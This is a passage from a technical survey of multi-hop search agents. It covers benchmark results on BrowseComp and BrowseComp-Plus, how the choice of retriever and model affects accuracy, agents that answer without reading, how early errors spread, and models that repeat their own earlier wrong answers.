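Claude Opus 5's 93.6% came from ten copies working in parallel. Each copy saw the whole question, had its own limit of 1 million tokens and could message the others. One copy led the team and submitted the answer. The team finished 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a 10-million-token budget. A team of five was 5.6 times as fast, so the second five copies added accuracy and cost but hardly any speed. In another arrangement, a lead agent created helpers that saw only its instructions, not the original question, and this scored 2.8 points above the single agent.

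When comparing scores such as 93% for one model and 90% for another, the first thing to check is how many agents each used. A single Mythos 5 agent scores more than two points below a single Opus 5 agent, but a team of Mythos 5 agents scores about that much above a single Opus 5 agent.

### Separating the model from the retriever

BrowseComp is also limited as a scientific test because it uses the live web. Search engines change their rankings without notice, and pages appear and disappear. When a system fails, its score doesn't show whether the model wrote a poor query or the search engine ranked the right page too low. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by taking questions from BrowseComp and replacing the web with a fixed collection of documents. The collection includes supporting documents that people verified for each question, and distractors chosen because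 they look relevant.

Because the collection stays the same, researchers can change the model while keeping the retriever, or the other way round. Chen and colleagues' best-known results date from 2025:

| Model | Retriever | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | BM25 | 3.86% |
| GPT-5 | BM25 | 55.9% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 70.1% |

The first two rows use the same questions, documents and word-matching retriever (BM25), so the 52-point gap between them must come from the models and how they run the search. The third row replaces BM25 with a dense retriever based on an 8-billion-parameter model. With this change, GPT-5 gained 14.2 points and made fewer searches. Its error rate fell by nearly a third, from 44.1% to 29.9%, with no change to the model doing the reasoning.

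These figures are out of date as a measure of how well frontier models search, but they still show that the retriever matters even when the model is capable. GPT-5 could rewrite a failed query as often as its budget allowed, and it still did much worse with the weaker retriever.

Scores on BrowseComp-Plus and BrowseComp are not directly comparable. The fixed collection in BrowseComp-Plus is certain to contain the supporting documents and is far smaller than the web, which makes the search easier, but a system can't use a commercial search engine or follow links out of the collection. Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard* ranks agents by the accuracy of their answers and lists the retriever each one used. It also ranks retrievers on their own, by how well they find the documents that people marked as relevant.

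Recent work uses the benchmark for controlled comparisons that are hard to do on the web. *ArcticSwarm*, for instance, compares a new way of coordinating several agents with an existing system, MiroFlow, giving both the same retriever, tools, judge, time limit and maximum number of agents and tool calls. Its baselines also include majority votes over repeated single-agent runs. Because a team of agents uses more computation than one agent, these baselines help show whether communication between agents improves results beyond what the extra computation would achieve.

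### Why small agents score lower

The 19.6% for Search-R1 on MuSiQue and the 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra on BrowseComp come from different questions, documents, search tools and graders. Some of the gap comes from stricter scoring, because BrowseComp's judge accepts a correct answer in different words and exact match does not. Search-o1's HotpotQA results give a rough idea of the effect, since its score was about 15 points higher under the looser of two scoring rules. A difference of that size would still leave most of the 72-point gap unexplained.

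Search-R1 also gets only three short passages per search, while Claude Opus 5 can open whole pages and spend millions of tokens on one question. But better tools can't fully explain the gap either, since Search-R1 scored only 3.86% on BrowseComp-Plus with the same retriever that GPT-5 used to score 55.9%.

That leaves the model's size and its training. Small agents have improved so much during 2026 that size now looks less important than it did:

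| Agent | Parameters | BrowseComp | Published or listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-Explore | 4 billion | 24.1% | April 2026 |
| LiteResearcher | 4 billion | 27.5% | April 2026 |
| MiroThinker | 8 billion | 31.1% | April 2026 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 30 billion | 43.4% | April 2026 |
| SearchArt | 27 billion | 70.1% | July 2026 |
| AREX, small | 4 billion | 70.7% | July 2026 |
| AREX, large | 122 billion | 82.5% | July 2026 |
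| AREX-2 | 27 billion | 84.0% | September 2026 |

The April figures come from Wizwand's *Agentic Search on BrowseComp*, which collects published results, and the AREX scores come from *AREX-2* (2026). The smaller AREX agent has about as many parameters as the smallest Search-R1, which scored 4.9% on MuSiQue. The AREX agent beats GPT-5's BrowseComp score by almost 16 points. It also outperforms Qwen3.5-35B, a model almost nine times its size, on five of the six benchmarks in *AREX* (2026).

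The comparison in *SearchArt* suggests that better search training does not explain all of this. Its training raised Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, from 61.0% to 70.1%. That is a substantial gain, but the model was already well ahead of the 30-billion-parameter agent in the April list before this training. Search-R1 started from Qwen2.5, an older generation, so a good part of its disadvantage probably comes from the weaker general ability of its base model.

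AREX-2 illustrates the same difficulty. Its developers added training tasks such as machine-learning engineering and programming but no new search tasks, and it still overtook the much larger AREX agent on BrowseComp. *AREX-2* treats this as evidence that skills from other long tasks carry over to search. That may well be true, but Steel.dev notes that AREX-2 is built on Qwen3.8-27B, while the earlier agents came from the Qwen3.5 family, so the gain can't be attributed to the new training alone. AREX-2 can also take up to 1,500 turns on a question, whereas the April results came from agents with context windows of 64,000 or 128,000 tokens.

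### Which difficulties have eased

Frontier models have become much better at identifying an obscure entity from an indirect description. They can also search for hundreds of steps, so one badly worded query or irrelevant page doesn't have to end the attempt. In 2025, even GPT-5 had serious difficulty with both. Limited context windows also seem to be less of a problem for long searches than they were, since Kimi K3's score depended little on compaction.

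The 91% score applies to BrowseComp, not to multi-hop questions in general. BrowseComp's answers are easy to check, which helps the agent as well as the grader. In the made-up film question, an agent can test a candidate against each condition, and most wrong candidates will fail at least one. The original *Parasite* question doesn't allow this kind of check. If a system wrongly takes Bong's birthplace to be Osaka, it will find that Osaka hosted the championships in 2007, and nothing in the question will contradict that answer. A chain of this kind can be harder to get right than its short length suggests. BrowseComp also asks for one short answer and scores only that, so it doesn't test whether a system can find every item on a long list or whether each step was grounded.

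The head-to-head results on plain RAG, graph indexes and hand-built pipelines still come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The trained agents in those comparisons also look weak by the standards of late 2026. Rerunning the comparisons with the newer 4-billion-parameter agents would be a better test and should not be very expensive.

The evidence that the retriever matters is stronger, because Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5 when it was a frontier model. A newer model might lose fewer than 14 points with BM25, or might recover the loss by searching more often. Repeating the test on BrowseComp-Plus with a 2026 model and both retrievers would show whether either happens, if the researchers also reported the number of searches.

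## Where is evidence lost within one hop?

A system can lose a fact at several stages of a single hop, and a better retriever fixes only one of them. In the second hop of the *Parasite* question, the system must write a query about Bong Joon-ho's birthplace, and the retriever must rank his page near the top. The system must then open the page, find the sentence that mentions Daegu, and use that city in its next step. A failure at any of these five stages can lead to the same wrong answer, but each needs a different fix.

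*R2-Searcher* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates evidence that a search never returned from evidence that the agent received but didn't use. It also distinguishes searches that return some of the needed facts from searches that return none. If a search finds the right film but not its director's birthplace, the agent should search for the birthplace. If it finds only pages about the 1982 horror film, the agent should add a detail to the query that rules that film out, such as the Palme d'Or.

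### Writing the query

A system can only search for things it can describe, and the page it needs may have little in common with the question. *DetouR* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Where was Nancy Lincoln's husband buried?" The system needs the page about Thomas Lincoln, whom the question doesn't name. One agent's first search returned Nancy Lincoln's page, which links to her husband's, but the agent then searched for Joseph Hanks instead.

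To see how much such links could help, they compared two ways of choosing the next search. In one, a language model wrote the queries. In the other, a program built them from the titles of pages that the retrieved pages linked to. Both methods used BM25 and five follow-up searches. The researchers picked the best five with knowledge of the gold evidence, so these figures are upper limits:

| Searches | Gold pages found, HotpotQA | Gold pages found, 2WikiMultiHopQA |
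|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 66.6% | 61.2% |
| Best five model-written queries | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Best five queries built from links | 85.8% | 83.9% |
| Both kinds together | 91.1% | 88.1% |

They also ran four ordinary agents. On HotpotQA, 53% to 73% of the gold pages that an agent never found were one link away from a page in its top three results. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the range was 39% to 78%.

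These datasets probably overstate the benefit of following links. Most HotpotQA questions come from hyperlinked pages, so a missing gold page is often one link away by design. 2WikiMultiHopQA has no hyperlinks, so the researchers added a link wherever one page's text contained another page's title. On the live web, where they had to infer links from names in the text, the average benefit was small.

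Agents also waste searches by asking for nearly the same thing twice. Chen and colleagues call a query a near-repeat of an earlier one if the two share at least 80% of all the different content words they contain. For example, "Bong Joon-ho director birthplace" and "Bong Joon-ho director birthplace city" share four words out of five. About a quarter of follow-up searches were near-repeats, and they found only 0.01 new gold pages each on average, compared with 0.20 for other searches on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.11 on HotpotQA.

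DetouR replaces a near-repeat with a search for a linked page. With a suitable method for passing the results to the model, this raised exact match by 1.5 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.6 on HotpotQA. The gains are small partly because, for about 80% of near-repeats, none of the available links led to a new gold page.

Rewording a query does not always lead to new evidence either. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents BRIGHT-Pro, a set of 739 questions from the Stack Exchange forums. Experts divided each question into the aspects that a good answer must cover, nearly four on average. The researchers inspected 175 runs in which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, searched for evidence. In one run, all seven searches explored the same half of a two-part question about climate records. In another, the agent phrased its query in very different ways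 across twelve searches, but the 60 results included only 28 different documents. It never reached the two most important aspects.

Zhao and colleagues describe both patterns as recurring but don't say how often they occurred. A test for shared words would miss both, because the queries looked new. A system could instead list the aspects it hasn't covered and check each new query against that list, if it can identify those aspects.

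### When a wrong guess helps

Guessing an answer before searching can help retrieval, because even a wrong guess can contain the right names. A model that incorrectly guesses Bong Joon-ho was born in Seoul might search for "Bong Joon-ho born in Seoul". That query should still find his page, which gives the correct city.

Sengupta and Wang (2026), in *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?*, built a method on this idea using Qwen2.5-7B. The model first answers from memory, then explains its answer as a few triples. Each triple serves as a query, and the model revises its answer after reading the results. On one HotpotQA question, the model wrongly connected a football player named Bannan to Penn State and the Big Ten Conference. The triple about his college team retrieved a passage showing that he had played for Colorado. Another passage covered Colorado's move to the Pac-12, the correct conference.

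Across 500 questions from each of the three standard datasets, the method averaged 20.2% exact match, compared with 17.3% for plain RAG. When the model had to give its final answer without seeing its guess and triples, the average fell to 14.4%. Hiding these left the model without an answer to fall back on when the retrieved text was no help, so the drop doesn't show that the guess improved the queries. A better test would count how many gold passages each set of queries found.

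The method fails when the model has no useful guess. On a question about an actor's 1940 film, the model couldn't name the film, so it put placeholders in its triples, and the search returned the wrong evidence. A guess therefore seems most useful when the model is already close to the answer. If a wrong guess leads to a page that appears to support it, the error can carry over into later hops.

### Ranking the results

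A retriever works only from the query, so the same retriever can look weak or strong depending on who writes the query. When Zhao and colleagues used the full forum question as the query, BM25 came twelfth out of thirteen retrievers. It scored 40.3 out of 100, against 68.0 for the best, on a measure that gives less credit for covering the same aspect again. When GPT-5-mini wrote the queries and searched three times, BM25 came sixth out of ten with 51.5. Only the top retriever, with 63.0, beat it by more than two points.

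Forum posts often describe a problem in everyday words, but the agent's follow-up queries contained concrete keywords that BM25 could match. When GPT-5-mini could decide how often to search, its answers scored 4.42 out of 5 with BM25 and 4.43 with the retriever that had ranked best, though it needed 5.7 searches with BM25 instead of 5.1. Rewording can't always make up for weak ranking. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 lost 14 points with BM25.

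*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves a different limit for dense retrievers. A typical dense retriever scores a document against a query by the dot product of their vectors, u · v, where u represents the query and v the document. If each vector contains d numbers, only some sets of documents can be the top-scoring results, whatever the query.

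The simplest case has d = 1. Suppose three documents have the vectors 1, 2 and 3. A positive query ranks them 3, 2, 1, and a negative query ranks them 1, 2, 3. No query can make documents 1 and 3 the top two, so this retriever cannot answer a question that needs exactly those two documents, however well it is trained. Adding a second number to each vector solves this case, but larger collections create the same problem in higher dimensions.

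The general result concerns a table with one row per query and one column per document. Each entry is +1 if the document is relevant and −1 if it is not. The table's sign rank is the lowest rank of any matrix of real numbers with the same pattern of signs. To rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one, for every query in the table, the vectors need at least this many dimensions:

d ≥ sign rank − 1

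For any fixed d, some tables exceed this limit. Weller and colleagues estimated when the limit would matter in practice by fitting vectors directly to the correct answers, without using any text. They required every possible pair of documents to be the top two for some query. They extrapolated that vectors of 1,024 numbers would fail at about 4 million documents, fewer than the 5.2 million Wikipedia abstracts that come with HotpotQA.

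Real questions need only a tiny fraction of those pairs, so the estimate doesn't mean that dense retrieval fails on HotpotQA. The limit also matters less when a system searches one hop at a time, because a query for Bong's birthplace needs one page rather than a particular combination of pages. If every document vector lies on a circle, two dimensions are in principle enough to make each document the top result for some query. Queries with several right pages, such as a request for every film that meets two conditions, are harder.

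### Keeping the right pages

A page can rank well and still never reach the model. Many systems combine the results of several searches and pass on only the best ten or so passages. A common way to combine them is reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a passage this score:

score = Σ 1 / (59 + rank)

The sum covers every list in which the passage appears. Chen and colleagues use the constant 59, and other systems use similar values. If Thomas Lincoln's page comes first in one list, it scores 1/60, or about 0.017. A page that comes tenth in two lists scores 2/69, or about 0.029, so it ranks higher. Favoring pages that appear in several lists makes sense if the searches are independent attempts at the same question. But in a multi-hop search, the most useful new page may appear in only one list, and near-duplicate queries push it further down the ranking.

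More searching can leave the model with worse evidence. For IRCoT on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the share of questions for which the model received every gold page peaked after two or three searches, then fell by 10.9 points. Leaving out the results of near-repeated queries reduced the fall to 0.3 points. Taking passages from each query's results in turn also avoided the decline.

DetouR keeps a passage if links connect it to pages that the question names, using Personalized PageRank as HippoRAG does. Without replacing any queries, this raised the share of complete evidence from 59.3% to 64.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 60.2% to 67.9% on HotpotQA, compared with taking passages in turn. A dedicated ranking model with 8 billion parameters did worse on 2WikiMultiHopQA (57.9%) and about as well on HotpotQA (68.1%). It compared each passage only with the question, so on 2WikiMultiHopQA it dropped nearly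 a fifth of the retrieved gold pages that the question didn't name.

Using both parts of DetouR raised exact match by an average of 4.0 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 1.4 on HotpotQA. Most of these tests used Qwen2.5-7B, which automatically received ten passages of 600 characters each. Many newer agents must instead choose which pages to open.

### Answering without opening a page

Agents that make this choice sometimes open nothing at all. Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, studied 12,000 trajectories from agents with two tools. One tool searched and returned extracts from five passages, and the other opened a passage in full. They ran four set-ups on 1,000 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue:

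- gpt-4o-mini, an older small OpenAI model
- gpt-5-mini with minimal reasoning effort
- gpt-5-mini with medium reasoning effort
- gpt-5-mini with minimal effort and a rule that it must open a passage before answering

With minimal reasoning effort and no rule, gpt-5-mini answered 22% of HotpotQA questions, 26% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 66% of MuSiQue questions without opening a passage. The prompt allowed this only when an extract already contained the exact answer, so some of these cases were legitimate, but many were not. On MuSiQue, it gave 515 wrong answers without opening a passage, compared with 43 for gpt-4o-mini and 123 for gpt-5-mini with medium effort.

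The rule worked through the software around the model. If the model tried to answer before opening a passage, the software rejected the answer and told it to read a promising result first. The model, retriever and reasoning effort stayed the same. An LLM judge scored the answers:

| Dataset | Questions answered without reading | Accuracy without reading | Change when forced to read | Change across all 1,000 questions |
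|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 215 | 58.1% | +14.9 points | +3.2 points |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 261 | 42.1% | +19.9 points | +5.3 points |
| MuSiQue | 617 | 22.5% | +14.9 points | +9.4 points |

The large gains apply only to questions on which the model had skipped reading. These made up 21.5% of HotpotQA questions, so a 14.9-point gain on them raises the overall score by 3.2 points (0.215 × 14.9). A developer can estimate the likely benefit for an agent by checking how often it answers without opening anything, which doesn't require knowing the right answers.

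A stricter prompt was much less effective than the rule. It removed the exception for exact answers and told the model to open a passage before responding. The model still skipped reading on 48% of MuSiQue questions, and accuracy changed by 0.0, −2.8 and +3.2 points on the three datasets.

It isn't clear how many of the wrong answers were pure guesses. Roh and Han checked 980 wrong answers that agents gave without reading, and found 24% of them in the first 300 characters of an unopened passage. Searching the full passages raised the figure to 60%. The agents had seen extracts of the five sentences most relevant to their query, so the share of wrong answers that came from extracts is probably between 24% and 60%.

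### Does the act of reading matter?

Roh and Han also tested whether the extra text alone explained the improvement. When the model tried to answer without reading, the software gave it the full text of the top-ranked passage without requiring it to call the reading tool. Accuracy changed by −0.1 points on HotpotQA, −7.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and +3.9 on MuSiQue. These results were well below the gains from forced reading.

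Part of the difference arose because the software presented the supplied text as a message from the user, and the model sometimes replied to that message instead of answering the question. On HotpotQA, the model got 53 questions right with forced reading but wrong with the supplied text. In 21 of these, it responded with conversational phrases, such as thanking the user or asking whether to reconsider.

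A follow-up on 500 MuSiQue questions presented the same text as the result of a tool call. This raised accuracy by 5.2 points, compared with 4.4 points when the text was in the user message and 8.2 for forced reading. Roh and Han suggest that the 3-point difference between the tool result and forced reading comes from the model committing to the reading action itself, though they don't consider this proven.

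There are simpler explanations. A model that has to read can choose the passage, and it chose the top-ranked one only half the time. It also took more steps when forced to read, averaging 5.0 on MuSiQue compared with 3.9 when the software supplied the text. To isolate the effect of the reading action, an experiment would have to supply the passage the model would have chosen and allow the same number of further steps.

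### More thinking, less reading

More reasoning does not reliably make a model read more. Roh and Han tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with no thinking and with a budget of 1,024 thinking tokens. With thinking, the share of questions the model answered without reading rose by 5.7 percentage points on HotpotQA, 24.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 42.6 on MuSiQue. It also got 44, 67 and 73 fewer questions right, out of 1,000 on each dataset. Skipped reading doesn't explain all the lost answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA, because some were cut off mid-sentence when the thinking budget interacted with the output limit.

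In one case, Gemini had to name the genus of the virus that causes a disease with fever, chills and possible liver damage. Without a thinking budget, it opened a passage about yellow fever and correctly answered *Flavivirus*. With the budget, it searched once, opened no passages, and repeated the symptoms in its answer without naming a genus.

For gpt-5-mini, by contrast, moving from minimal to medium effort greatly reduced the number of wrong answers given without reading, and accuracy on MuSiQue rose from 34.2% to 67.1%. At medium effort, the rule no longer helped. In a smaller test with 100 questions per dataset, it left accuracy unchanged on HotpotQA and lowered it by 7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4 points on MuSiQue. It also raised the share of 2WikiMultiHopQA runs that reached the ten-step limit from 15% to 35%.

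Such a rule therefore helps models that skip reading but may hinder those that don't. Roh and Han did not test a frontier model. In a check with Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, only one of seven comparisons showed a clear gain.

Larger and newer models can still fail to look anything up. *Pistis Technical Report* (Pistis Team, ByteDance, 2026) describes failures of the team's own search agents, which have 9 and 27 billion parameters and work with images as well as text. One question showed a lunar rover and asked on which day in 2024 its cancellation was announced. The agent recognised NASA's VIPER rover but wrote that it couldn't use the internet, although it had a search tool. It considered several dates from memory and answered 28 August, citing an invented source. The correct date was 17 July.

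### Reading among distractors

A model can open the right page and still miss the right fact. Roh and Han looked at 1,863 cases in which gpt-5-mini had read something both with and without the rule. The rule got the model to read, but once the model had opened gold evidence, the rule made no measurable difference to the odds of a wrong answer.

After improving which passages the model received, but before replacing any queries, Chen and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by where the evidence was lost. Reading caused more than half of these errors. The model had every gold page in 55% of the wrong answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 57% on HotpotQA. In almost all the others, the searches had missed at least one gold page.

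When the ten retrieved passages included all the gold pages, Qwen2.5-7B answered 43.8% of questions correctly on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 51.3% on HotpotQA. When given only the gold pages, it answered 48.8% and 57.3% correctly. The difference of five or six points roughly measures how much the distractors lowered accuracy. The effect may be larger, because the gold-only test also included questions where the agents had not found all the evidence, and those are probably harder on average.

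Even without distractors, the model failed on about half the questions. Exact match is a strict measure, but that can't easily explain all of these failures. The low scores also fit the KET-RAG results, where the retrieved text contained the right answer far more often than the system gave it. For a small model, better search alone leaves much of the problem unsolved.

Long contexts also make evidence harder to find, especially when the key sentence shares no words with the question. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) hides a single relevant sentence in a long text. One places a character next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model must know that the opera house is in Dresden, much as a search agent must recognise that a page about Thomas Lincoln answers a question about Nancy Lincoln's husband. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but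 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kimi K3's high BrowseComp score with a full million-token window suggests that frontier models do much better. But BrowseComp doesn't measure reading alone, because an agent that overlooks a fact on one page can find it again on another, while in a private collection the fact may appear only once.

### When documents and memory disagree

A model may also read a fact correctly and then prefer what it remembers, or abandon a correct memory because of a misleading passage. Sengupta and Wang's results give some idea of how often answers change for the better or worse, because their model answered each question from memory before it read anything. Exact match was the test of correctness:

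| Dataset (500 questions each) | Right from memory | Of these, wrong after retrieval | Wrong from memory, then right after retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 127 | 45 | 66 |
| HotpotQA | 71 | 22 | 55 |
| MuSiQue | 13 | 4 | 42 |

Retrieval corrected 163 answers and spoiled 71, so it helped overall. But the 71 spoiled answers were a third of those the model had originally got right. Some of them may have changed only in wording. The figures also don't show whether a document contradicted the model's memory or merely distracted it.

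One possible remedy is to keep the first answer when the model is confident in it. Sengupta and Wang measured confidence as the average probability that the model gave to the words of its answer. About 200 of the 500 questions in each dataset passed the threshold and skipped retrieval. Exact match rose from 29.6% to 30.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but fell from 20.8% to 18.1% on HotpotQA and from 10.2% to 7.2% on MuSiQue.

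On MuSiQue, the probability the model assigned to the words in its answer was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Only 13 of the 500 answers from memory were correct, so at least about 187 of the 200 that skipped retrieval must have been wrong.

No single rule settles every such conflict. A model should normally follow a company's own records about its staff, but be more sceptical of an anonymous web page that moves Bong's birthplace to Osaka. When a conflict is serious, the safest response is often to search again for an independent source, but the agent must first notice the conflict and have enough budget left.

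### Evidence that doesn't settle the answer

In other cases, a search succeeds but has little influence on the answer. The Pistis Team describe an agent that was asked whether an artwork in a picture and Marcel Duchamp's *Bicycle Wheel* are both installation art. An image search correctly identified the first work as a birdcage piece by Daniel Spoerri. The agent considered that both works might count as installation art in a broad sense, but it answered no when the reference answer was yes.

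The report presents this as a case in which retrieved evidence failed to constrain the answer, but it is not a very clear example. The search result gave the work's title and artist but not its classification, and art historians could reasonably disagree about the label. The agent lacked a source that settled the question. It stopped searching once it had identified the work, although the question was about its category. The report describes individual cases like this one and gives no rates.

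One remedy is to make the agent record what each piece of evidence supports. The Pistis Team used an automated procedure to improve the software around their 27-billion-parameter agent. The improved software keeps a list of candidate answers, with the sources for and against each answer and the conditions that answer has not yet met. For the artwork question, such a list could show that the agent had evidence for the artist but none for the category.

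On 500 questions that required searching with images, the new software raised the agent's accuracy from 26.8% to 28.6%, a difference of only nine questions. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in place of the team's own model, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 32.6%. GPT-5.5 gained 47 correct answers and lost 27, so the improvement is less likely to be chance. But the software also included other changes, such as instructions for repairing failed queries. Switching off only the list would show how much of the gain came from tying answers to their evidence.

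## Why do early errors spread, and when are they corrected?

A mistake in one hop usually spoils the hops after it, because the next query contains the wrong name. In the simplest model of this, every hop succeeds with the same probability p, the hops are independent, and the system never repairs an error. A chain of n hops then succeeds with probability pⁿ. A system that gets each hop right 90% of the time would complete the three hops of the *Parasite* question 73% of the time:

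0.9³ = 0.729

Repair makes a large difference. If the system catches and fixes half of its errors before they spread, each hop succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95:

0.95³ ≈ 0.857

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues use the version without repair as an illustration. They note that its assumptions resemble those of a 2023 argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and they show that real models break these assumptions.

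### Where the simple model goes wrong

Hops differ in difficulty. If a system's chances of success on three hops are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72, the average is 0.9, but the chain succeeds 70.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% if every hop had a 0.9 chance.

Differences between questions matter more, because they make errors cluster. Suppose a system gets every hop right on half of its questions and gets each hop right 80% of the time on the other half. Its average is again 0.9 per hop. Over 20 hops, the simple model gives a 12% success rate, but the true rate is 51%, nearly all of it from the easy questions. Multiplying average accuracy across hops can therefore greatly underestimate the reliability of long chains.

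Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, told them which word to look up at each turn, and asked them to keep a running total. When the researchers put more mistakes into the earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reason before answering were not affected. The task involved arithmetic but no searching. In a search, a wrong bridge entity does further damage by changing which pages the retriever returns.

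A checker can also spoil steps that were right. If it repairs a share r of the wrong steps and spoils a share h of the right ones, the chance that a step is right after checking is:

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r

If a system gets 90% of its hops right (p = 0.9) and a checker fixes half of the wrong ones (r = 0.5), the checker breaks even when it also makes 5.6% of the right hops wrong. At 10%, each hop succeeds 86% of the time and the three-hop chain 64% of the time, which is worse than no checking. For a system that already gets 99% of its hops right, the break-even point is about 0.5%, so a stronger system needs a checker that introduces far fewer errors.

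### A wrong bridge entity

Suppose a system searches for the director of *Parasite* and leaves out the Palme d'Or. It finds the 1982 horror film and continues from there:

| Hop | What the system finds | Is the fact correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charles Band directed *Parasite* | yes, for the 1982 film |
| 2 | Charles Band was born in Los Angeles | yes |
| 3 | no World Athletics Championships in Los Angeles | yes |

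Every page is accurate, and each claim matches its page. The system's only mistake is picking the wrong film, and a check that compares each claim with its source would miss it.

The system can tell from the dead end at the third hop that something is wrong, because the question is about a city that hosted the championships. It should work backwards, first confirming Band's birthplace and then checking whether his film meets every condition in the question. The 1982 film did not win the Palme d'Or, so the system should search for the director again with the prize in the query.

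The system may instead change the question to fit what it has found. It could answer 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Olympics, which included athletics. It could replace the birthplace with the country of birth and answer 2022, when Eugene, Oregon, hosted the championships. It could even find a source that seems to support 1932, when Los Angeles also hosted the Olympics, because athletics' governing body decided in 1913 that the Games would serve as its world championships.

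Mistakes like these are common in failed searches. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,243 failed trajectories from eight open models and identified the error that set each one on the wrong path. In 19.1% of them, the agent had accepted an answer that broke a condition in the question, for example by relaxing the condition or explaining away a contradiction. Another category covers facts attached to the wrong target, including mix-ups between things with the same name.

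Whether an early error leads to a dead end depends on the later hops. Only 18 cities hosted the championships up to 2025, so most wrong birthplaces would yield no answer, though Osaka would yield a plausible one. If the question had asked for the birthplace's population, Los Angeles would have yielded an answer just as Daegu would, and the system would have had no sign of the error.

### How long errors stay hidden

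Agents recover fairly well from failures they can see. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), single agents still correctly answered about 73% of questions on which a website had refused access to a page. When one agent delegated the searching to another, the figure was only 52% to 54%. The agent writing the answer received the other's final response but not the error message, which may explain part of the difference.

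A wrong bridge entity produces no error message. In the failed runs that Liang and colleagues studied, agents made an average of 16.7 tool calls after the decisive error, and 45% of all tool calls came after it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that, in a set of failed agent runs, the median time for an error to become visible was five steps for invented facts, six for bad decisions and 8.5 for misread evidence, although the last figure comes from only ten cases. Evidence against the error is often available in the meantime. In 90% of the failed runs of one system, Magentic-One, the record contained contradicting evidence that the system didn't use.

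These samples contain only failures, so they can't show how often agents notice an error and go on to succeed. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing normal runs of scientific agents with runs that the researchers had disturbed. When the effects of a disturbance outlasted the turn in which they first appeared, they later disappeared in 17.1% of cases and persisted to the end in 82.9%. The tasks were scientific problems, so the rate may differ for search.

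Decisive errors can also occur late. Liang and colleagues found 45.9% of them in the final third of the trajectory. In a quarter of all the failures, the agent had retrieved text containing the right answer, usually by the time it made the decisive error.

### Replaying a model's own mistake

A model can also see the evidence against an error and repeat it anyway. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, measured how often this happens, using four open models with 30 to 120 billion parameters. The main experiment had no search tool:

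1. Each model answered the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus from memory.
2. The researchers kept the wrong answers for which they could assemble passages containing the right one. This left 1,843 pairs of a model and a question, covering 709 different questions.
3. They asked each question again, either with no earlier answer in the conversation or with the model's own wrong answer in one of three forms. It appeared as a hesitant guess by the model, as a confident statement by the model, or as the claim of a user who was certain of it and asked for confirmation.
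4. They supplied no documents, related text without the answer, part of the evidence, or passages containing the answer.

The combinations came to 26,665 test conditions. When the passages contained the answer, accuracy changed as follows, compared with the same passages and no earlier answer:

| Model | Pairs | Confident wrong answer from the model | User insisting on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
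| Nemotron 3 Nano, 30B | 523 | −16.1 points | −32.9 points |
| gpt-oss, 120B | 493 | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 542 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 35B | 285 | 0.0 | −3.5 |

Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73% to 57% after its own confident mistake and to 40% when the user insisted. The other three models, all of similar or larger size, almost always corrected themselves when the answer was in their context and the user wasn't insisting. Sticking to an earlier answer is therefore a weakness of particular models.

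The gpt-oss model lost accuracy in a different way. Of the 468 questions it had answered correctly when shown no earlier answer, it declined to answer 34 when the user insisted and adopted the wrong answer on only 19. Some of the 34 may have been refusals to confirm the wrong answer, because the user had asked for confirmation. This condition changed both the speaker and the wording, so the results don't separate the effect of pressure from the effect of the request.

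Models were much more likely to repeat the mistake when the evidence was incomplete, as it often is when an agent is in the middle of a search. After a confident wrong answer, the models repeated it in 53% of the answers they gave with partial evidence and 82% of those they gave with text that was only related. Gemma had declined to answer 383 questions when it saw only related text. When its earlier wrong answer was added as a confident statement, it repeated that answer on 160 of them.

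Pagadala and colleagues also ran Qwen3.5 and Nemotron as search agents. Showing them 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of gold documents they retrieved by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (95% interval −5 to 6). In another experiment, with about 25 questions per model, the software placed a gold page at the top of the first results, but the agents opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of runs.

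Putting the decisive passage directly into the context worked much better. Compared with supplying a neutral passage, it raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron. The intervals are wide (35 to 66 points and 8 to 40), but both exclude zero. Nemotron gained less partly because, in 19 of 51 runs, it searched until it reached the 20-round limit and gave no answer, although the passage had been in its context from the start. It was right in 21 of the 26 runs where it answered in the required format.

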